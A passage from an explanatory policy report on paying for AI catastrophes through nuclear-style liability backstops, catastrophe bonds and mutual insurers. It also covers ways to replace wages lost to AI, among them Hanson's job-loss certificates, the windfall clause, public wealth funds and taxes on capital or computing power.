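Collecting money after an accident would be riskier with AI companies than with utilities. A utility can keep selling electricity from its other plants while it pays its share. If a flaw in one AI model led customers to abandon similar models, every company in the scheme could lose revenue just when its payment was due, and some might no longer exist. AI companies should therefore pay at least part of the second layer in advance.

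Rapid change is a problem for both approaches. The nuclear limits adjust for inflation every five years, and Trout's survey would fix the fee scale for perhaps a year. In a fast takeoff, models could become far more capable before the next survey. Experts could estimate the risks of much larger models in advance, but they would be guessing about systems that don't exist yet.

Unlike a reactor, which stays in one place, a model can harm people in dozens of countries at once. The international nuclear agreement that the United States has joined would add only about $57 million in compensation for an accident in the United States, and a similar agreement for AI would cover very little of a $100 billion loss. If the United States paid foreign victims, its taxpayers could owe enormous sums, but if it didn't, companies would have less reason to prevent harm abroad. The United States would also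 struggle to collect fees for its scheme from a Chinese developer whose model anyone could download for free.

Finally, a nuclear accident is easy to recognise, and every other American property and liability policy excludes it, so it is clear which scheme has to pay. But AI losses could appear as thousands of separate cyberattacks, medical errors and business failures. CSIS warns that lawyers could spend a decade arguing over what counts as an AI catastrophe. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought until January 2024 over about $1.4 billion, because the insurers said an exclusion for acts of war applied. CSIS wants the law to define the kind of model failure and the size of loss that would qualify, and to name the official who decides.

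### Objections to a backstop

Critics of the Price-Anderson Act call it a subsidy for dangerous work. Suppose each reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of an accident costing the public $100 billion. The $83.7 billion above the Act's liability limit then adds an expected cost of about $840,000 per reactor each year, which falls on victims or taxpayers. For comparison, the average annual premium for a site with one reactor is about $1.1 million.

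Trout and colleagues point out that the system has so far earned the government a little money. That record proves little, because on these figures an accident of that size would happen about once in a thousand years, and the Act is less than 70 years old.

An AI backstop can make companies less careful even if the government never has to pay. It also has value from the day the government promises it, just as fire insurance does in a year without a fire. Both points count against CSIS's argument that if private insurance develops well, the government would never have to pay and so the backstop would cost nothing.

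Charging the right price is politically difficult. The federal flood insurance programme has long struggled to set premiums that match the risk and to cover its costs. AI companies would have even more to gain from low premiums, and governments that see AI as vital to national security might willingly keep them low. With Trout's survey, officials would not set the probabilities themselves, but they would still choose the experts, write the questions and decide how much each disaster would cost.

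Limits on liability can also leave victims unpaid. In the $100 billion nuclear accident, victims would receive about 16% of their losses unless Congress acted. In return, the law makes payment quicker and more certain. Plant owners must give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation. At Three Mile Island, insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families.

In a companion paper on liability, also from 2024, Trout proposes making AI developers strictly liable up to a limit. Bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay, so compulsory insurance and a liability limit well above the company's wealth would make it pay more than it would now. Trout doubts that a limit much above $200 billion would make companies more careful, and thinks it would mainly lead them to scale back their work. That could be good if the risks of the work they gave up outweighed its benefits.

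A catastrophe could also destroy the government that would have to pay. Trout accepts that a government cannot compensate anyone after human extinction, so for that risk the programme is in effect a tax that makes dangerous training more expensive. The tax would have to be very high, since even a 1 in a million chance of killing all Americans would add $3.4 billion to the fee for a training run.

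Even a smaller disaster could reduce the government's tax revenue just as victims' claims arrived, if it caused the shares of leading AI-related companies to collapse. Trout and colleagues report that since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, these companies have accounted for about three-quarters of the returns on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

### Catastrophe bonds

Investors could take on some of the risk before it reached the government. An insurer might sell $1 billion of catastrophe bonds and keep the money in a trust. If a specified AI disaster happened, the money would pay claims. Otherwise the investors would get it back with high interest. Trout and colleagues consider such bonds one possible way to pay for AI catastrophes, alongside a mutual insurer and a government backstop.

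Some advocates hope the bonds would also show how likely a disaster is. If investors stood to lose everything in a disaster and wanted 10% a year more than on a safe bond, they would presumably think the probability of one was below 10% a year. But outside investors know far less about AI models than the developers do, so someone would still have to assess the risk for them. The price also wouldn't reflect the risk of extinction, because higher interest can't compensate investors for a disaster that kills them.

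The bonds are expensive, since every dollar of cover ties up a dollar of investors' money. They provide only about 0.5% of the cover in the cyber insurance market. They could add to the private layers of an AI scheme, but would probably remain a small part of it.

### Steps towards a backstop in 2026

The United States has no backstop for catastrophic AI losses. The Trump administration wants AI companies to be liable for harm, but Eastland notes that this leaves open who would pay. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a layered scheme like the one for nuclear accidents, but to collect data on AI incidents before setting its terms. Waiting for data would make the prices more accurate, but in a fast takeoff a catastrophe might come before there was enough. Congress could avoid some of the delay by deciding now who would declare an AI catastrophe and which companies would contribute, and setting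 the amounts later.

Cyber insurance shows how slowly such plans can move. By November 2023, the Treasury had tentatively concluded in favour of a federal role in catastrophic cyber risk, according to Claims Journal's *Federal Cyber Insurance Backstop Is Warranted With Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2023). In May 2026, the think tank FDD (2026) was still urging the Treasury to recommend a separate cyber programme to Congress. It argued that terrorism probably accounts for only a fraction of the cyber losses that companies want to insure. A cyber backstop could cover some AI-assisted attacks, but not a pandemic started with AI's help.

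*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes that the leading AI companies start with a mutual insurer, which would enforce standards and have members review each other's incidents. The mutual could become the second layer of a public scheme. Dattani, like Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company.

China has gone further in using public policy to expand insurance for new technology. Guidelines from March 2026 call for a national system of risk reserves to support specialised insurance in priority industries, with trials in three regions. CSIS says the aim is to speed up the adoption of technology, so the reserves are not mainly a defence against AI catastrophes.

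The government's cheapest next step may be to extend an exercise it already runs for the terrorism insurance programme. Each year the Treasury describes a hypothetical attack and requires insurers to estimate their losses. The 2026 scenario, set in Ashburn, already includes cyber losses as well as property damage and workers' compensation claims. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) wants the government to run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. The estimates could show which insurers would fail and how large a loss would be left for the government, though not how likely a disaster was.

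## Insurance and public funds for lost income

A takeoff could leave many people without earnings even if it caused none of the disasters that a government backstop would cover. Most people own little besides their ability to work, and if machines do most of the work, most income goes to the machines' owners. Proposals to replace lost wages include insurance that workers buy in advance, pledges by AI companies, public ownership and taxes.

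### Labour's share and wages

Labour's share of income can fall almost to zero without anyone's pay falling. In the simplest case that Trammell and Korinek consider, machines can do everything people can, so total output is what machines and people produce combined. Suppose machines produce 40 and people 60, and investment in more machines raises machine output by 30% a year. After ten years, total output has grown sixfold and labour's share has dropped from 60% to about 10%. After twenty years, the share is below 1%, although people still earn 60.

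Wages rise if machines are good but imperfect substitutes for people, because some human work becomes more valuable as machines become plentiful. With an elasticity of substitution of 2, wages grow in proportion to the square root of output, so a 100-fold increase in output raises wages tenfold. Labour's share of income falls from 60% to 6%.

But wages can also fall, because people need equipment and land to work with. Suppose equipment earns a third of the income in businesses that employ people. If robots become four times as efficient, investors move money from those businesses into robots until wages halve, unless people's own productivity doubles too. Scarce land can also lower wages. If machines are perfect substitutes for people and only machines improve, wages fall towards zero as more machines compete for the same land. But if natural resources earn 5% of income, wages still rise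 as long as the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour is below 20.

In a model by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise while machines take over tasks, then fall and stagnate at a low level once machines can do everything. Trammell and Korinek consider the early rise robust, but think the later fall depends on how the transition unfolds. Demand for human workers may also persist in childcare, sport and religious services, just as people kept spending money on horses and sailboats after engines replaced them. Economic theory cannot predict what the remaining human work would pay.

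Wages also vary widely around the average. Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants whose skills differ from those of the local population. Total wages rise, but people in the jobs that the newcomers do best can lose income and may be unable to learn the skills that now pay well.

Economic statistics may give little warning of a sudden AI takeoff. When Trammell and Korinek revised their survey in September 2025, growth was not accelerating and capital's share of income had risen only modestly. They point out that this does not rule out a sudden change, because a takeoff that starts in AI research would barely show in such data beforehand. People who wait for wages to fall before they buy insurance or shares may therefore buy too late.

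### Insurance that pays if machines take most jobs

Hanson has proposed a way to insure workers against sudden job loss to machines without an insurance company. A fund would hold shares, bonds and property from around the world, and split each unit into two certificates. The holder of the first would get the whole unit if machines suddenly took most jobs before a set date, and otherwise the holder of the second would get it. Workers would buy the first kind, and investors would buy the second. Hanson's example of a trigger is a fall in labour force participation from above 35% to below 10% in under ten years.

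Suppose a unit costs $100, with the job-loss certificate costing $5 and the other certificate $95. A worker who spends $1,000 gets 200 job-loss certificates. If the trigger occurs, they become 200 units, worth $20,000 at today's prices. If the date passes without it, the worker's certificates are worthless, and investors get a $100 unit for each $95 certificate they bought. Workers would build up their holdings gradually and switch to certificates with later dates as each date approached.

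Hanson expects the price of the certificates to show how likely the event is, but the price also depends on how much the fund would be worth after the event. If the chance is 5% and the fund would be worth four times as much after the event, the job-loss certificate should cost about 17% of a unit, so anyone who read the price as a probability would think the event more than three times as likely as it is.

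Hanson estimates that a worker earning $30,000 a year, with a 1% annual chance of losing the job, could insure one year's wages for about $300 a year. To replace the wage permanently, the worker would need a payout of $600,000 if investments returned 5% a year, and the insurance would cost $6,000 a year. Trammell and Korinek expect returns on capital to be much higher after a takeoff. At a 20% return, a payout of $150,000 would be enough, and the insurance would cost $1,500 a year, or 5% of the wage.

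Many low-paid workers could not afford even that. Hanson suggests that technology companies could buy certificates for their employees, and cities or regions for their residents. Regulators would first have to let ordinary workers buy such assets.

### Bonds or a share of capital

The assets behind the insurance matter as much as its price. Suppose average income is $50,000 today. One policy promises $500,000 from ordinary bonds, and another holds $500,000 in a world fund whose value rises in line with average income. Machines then take most jobs, and average income either doubles or rises tenfold.

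| Outcome | Average income | Payout from bonds | Payout from the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income doubles | $100,000 | $500,000 (5 years of average income) | $1 million (10 years) |
| Income rises tenfold | $500,000 | $500,000 (1 year) | $5 million (10 years) |

If prices stayed the same, the bonds would still buy as many goods as before. But their owner would lose out to much richer people when buying anything scarce, such as a home in a popular city. Bonds can also lose value if interest rates rise before they pay out. A bond that pays $3 a year forever is worth $100 when interest rates are 3%, but only $15 when they are 20%.

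The fund would keep up with average income only if it owned the assets that produce the growth. Much of the growth would come from newly built machines, which belong to whoever paid for them, so the fund would have to reinvest its returns. It could also miss the largest gains if they went to companies that had not yet sold shares to the public.

### Whether the insurance would pay in time

A commenter on Overcoming Bias asked whether markets would stay solvent and liquid in so strange a future. Hanson's design largely deals with solvency, because the fund already owns everything it will have to hand over. Liquidity is less certain, since millions of people might sell units at once to pay for food and rent, though they could live off dividends instead.

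The larger danger is political. If most people had lost their jobs and only a fifth had bought certificates, the rest would have good reason to vote for a tax on the payouts. Unrest could also hurt insured people, although Hanson replies that there would be less unrest if more people were insured. The certificates would also be worthless if courts stopped enforcing property rights.

The trigger could easily come too late. Labour force participation counts people who are looking for work as well as people who have it. If half of all workers lost their jobs and kept applying for new ones, participation would not fall at all. A fall in participation from 60% to 12% would also trigger no payment. Hanson partly answers this by saying that workers who lose their jobs early can sell their certificates, which should gain value as the trigger looks more likely. If the price in the example rose from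 $5 to $50, selling 200 certificates would raise $10,000. A better trigger would use the share of adults who have jobs, and pay in several steps as it fell.

### Other ways to replace lost wages

The main alternatives don't require each worker to buy anything.

| Method | Who pays | When the money arrives | Effect of a sudden takeoff | Reach across borders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job-loss insurance | Workers, and investors if the trigger occurs | After the trigger, or earlier through sales | Nobody can join late | Anyone allowed to buy the fund |
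| Windfall clause | Shareholders of companies that signed | After profits become enormous | Pays a lot if one company wins, little if many do | Can pay people anywhere |
| Public wealth fund | Shareholders if the state takes shares, taxpayers if it buys them | Yearly, from the start | Grows with the companies it owns | Usually citizens only |
| Tax on profits or capital | Owners of companies and other capital | After a law passes and companies file returns | Revenue grows quickly, but the law may lag | Only what a country can tax |
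| Tax on computing power | Data-centre owners, and probably their customers | As companies use chips | Revenue lags if software drives progress | Only countries with data centres |

Governments could use money from any of these public sources for direct transfers, such as a basic income. A government with working payment systems could borrow to start them within weeks, before new tax revenue arrived.

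### The windfall clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies make a binding promise to donate part of any extremely large profits. The promise works like an income tax, with brackets that depend on the company's profits as a share of world output.

| Profits as a share of world output | Share of profits in this bracket that the company donates |
|---|---|
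| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

World output is now about $110 trillion a year, so a company making $200 billion in profit would owe about $900 million. In an example from O'Keefe and colleagues, a company makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes $488 billion, about a tenth of its profit, which would come to about $49 each for ten billion people.

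The clause would replace lost wages on a large scale only if one company dominated the world economy. A company whose profits equalled half of world output would owe almost 22% of world output. But a hundred companies that each earned 0.1% of world output, or 10% in total, would owe nothing. The clause therefore suits a discontinuous takeoff inside a single project much better than one in which many competitors share the gains.

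Signing early costs little, because enormous profits are unlikely for any one company. O'Keefe and colleagues put the present cost at about $650 million for a company with a 1% chance of the profits in their example. At the 10% discount rate they give, the cost would be closer to $1 billion. They argue that company law would allow such a promise for the same reason it allows stock options, which can also cost little when granted and later be worth billions.

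A company that has signed a windfall clause might struggle to compete for investors against one that hasn't. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, modelled the race between AI developers and found that companies often gain by joining anyway, and more often when the race is more dangerous. In the model, they rarely want to withdraw later, even after learning how capable their rivals are. Real companies might use accounting tricks to shift profits, or break the promise. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall, but point out that the clause requires the consent of a few companies instead of a political majority.

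### Public wealth funds

A public wealth fund would give citizens a share of AI companies before anyone knows how valuable those companies will become. OpenAI proposed one in April 2026 in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a paper it describes as early and exploratory. By July, the company had discussed giving the US government 5% of its shares. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, chief executive Sam Altman wanted every leading American developer to contribute the same share to a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth.

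A 5% stake in OpenAI was worth about $42.6 billion. If a fund paid out 5% of that annually, every American would get about $6 a year. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a far larger fund, created by a one-time tax of 50% of the stock of the biggest AI companies. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his office, estimates that a 5% dividend would pay each American more than $1,000 a year. *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a survey in which 69% supported a stock transfer of that size.

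Even the Sanders fund would have to grow about 30-fold to pay everyone $30,000 a year. It could grow that much in a takeoff, without further legislation. But fast-growing AI companies may reinvest all their earnings in chips instead of paying dividends. The fund would then have to sell shares to pay citizens, and would own less of the companies by the time people most needed the income.

Public ownership also affects safety. Sanders wants a commission to use the fund's votes to block harmful decisions. But Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) notes that a government with a stake in OpenAI would have a financial interest in decisions about whether to limit the release of the company's models. The same conflict would arise over a speed limit, since slower progress could mean smaller dividends.

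Some companies have made their own commitments. In October 2026, Anthropic said it would put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund if stockholders approved. The fund might give to charities or pay "specific populations", but the company has said little about who would benefit (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*). The board could add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% (Diamandis, 2026, *You’re Going to Own a Piece of AI*). Diamandis calculates that this fund and a gift of SpaceX shares to American children would together equal about two days of American pay.

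### Taxes and transfers

Taxes can raise far more money, but many governments tax wages more heavily than capital. Suppose a government takes 30% of wages and 10% of capital income. If labour's share of income is 60%, the government collects 22% of output. If labour's share falls to 5%, the government collects 11%. But if output has grown tenfold, that 11% is five times the old revenue, so the government could afford large transfers without raising any tax rate.

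This supports the view of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that fast growth should create the tax base for shared prosperity. He suggests in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that taxes on the relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax could pay for a basic income. Computing power would be easier to measure than profits, but a tax on it would miss much of the growth from a software explosion. If better algorithms made every chip 100 times as productive, a fixed tax per chip would raise no more money than before.

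Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* ties its recommendations for the United States to the unemployment rate. At about 5%, it recommends expanding investment accounts and offering wage insurance, which compensates people who have to take lower-paid jobs. At 10%, the priority would be more generous unemployment benefits. If unemployment reached unprecedented levels, the government might need a basic income or a sovereign wealth fund. Anthropic is least certain about this last stage, which could arrive within months in a fast takeoff. A fund set up then would also have to buy shares after most of their rise in value.

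The unemployment rate has the opposite flaw to Hanson's participation rate, because it leaves out people who have given up looking for work. Anthropic therefore wants governments to watch participation, wages and labour's share of income as well. It also wants them to modernise benefit systems now, so that payments can grow quickly. OpenAI's paper also proposes safety-net programmes that respond quickly, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026).

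### Countries without AI companies

Most of these plans would share American profits with Americans. A country whose workers lost their jobs to foreign AI would have less wage income to tax and few AI companies of its own to tax instead. Hanson makes a similar point about regions, and therefore wants workers to hold assets from around the world.

A government could do the same for its citizens by buying foreign shares before a takeoff, much as Norway has bought foreign shares with its oil money. The British member of parliament Liam Byrne has called for a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026). Poor countries could not afford to buy many shares. The windfall clause has an advantage for them, because O'Keefe and colleagues designed it so that the money could go to people in any country.

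### What governments have adopted

None of the American plans for a public stake in the leading AI companies appears to have become law by early December 2026. A White House order of February 2025 began work on a national wealth fund, but WinBuzzer's *OpenAI Pitches Government Stake Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that officials had not decided how large any OpenAI stake would be or how the government would legally hold it. According to the White House's *Lead the World in SI*, the government has reached a deal for 10% of the chipmaker Intel. The deal shows that the government is willing to own technology shares, but it does not give citizens a dividend.

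The closest existing programme is Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children. In remarks published by govinfo, the government's document archive, President Trump predicted that they would give young Americans $3 trillion to $4 trillion over 15 years. Anthropic says such accounts can currently hold only index funds, and wants to let them own stakes in AI companies. The accounts would do little for adults who lost their jobs in the next few years.
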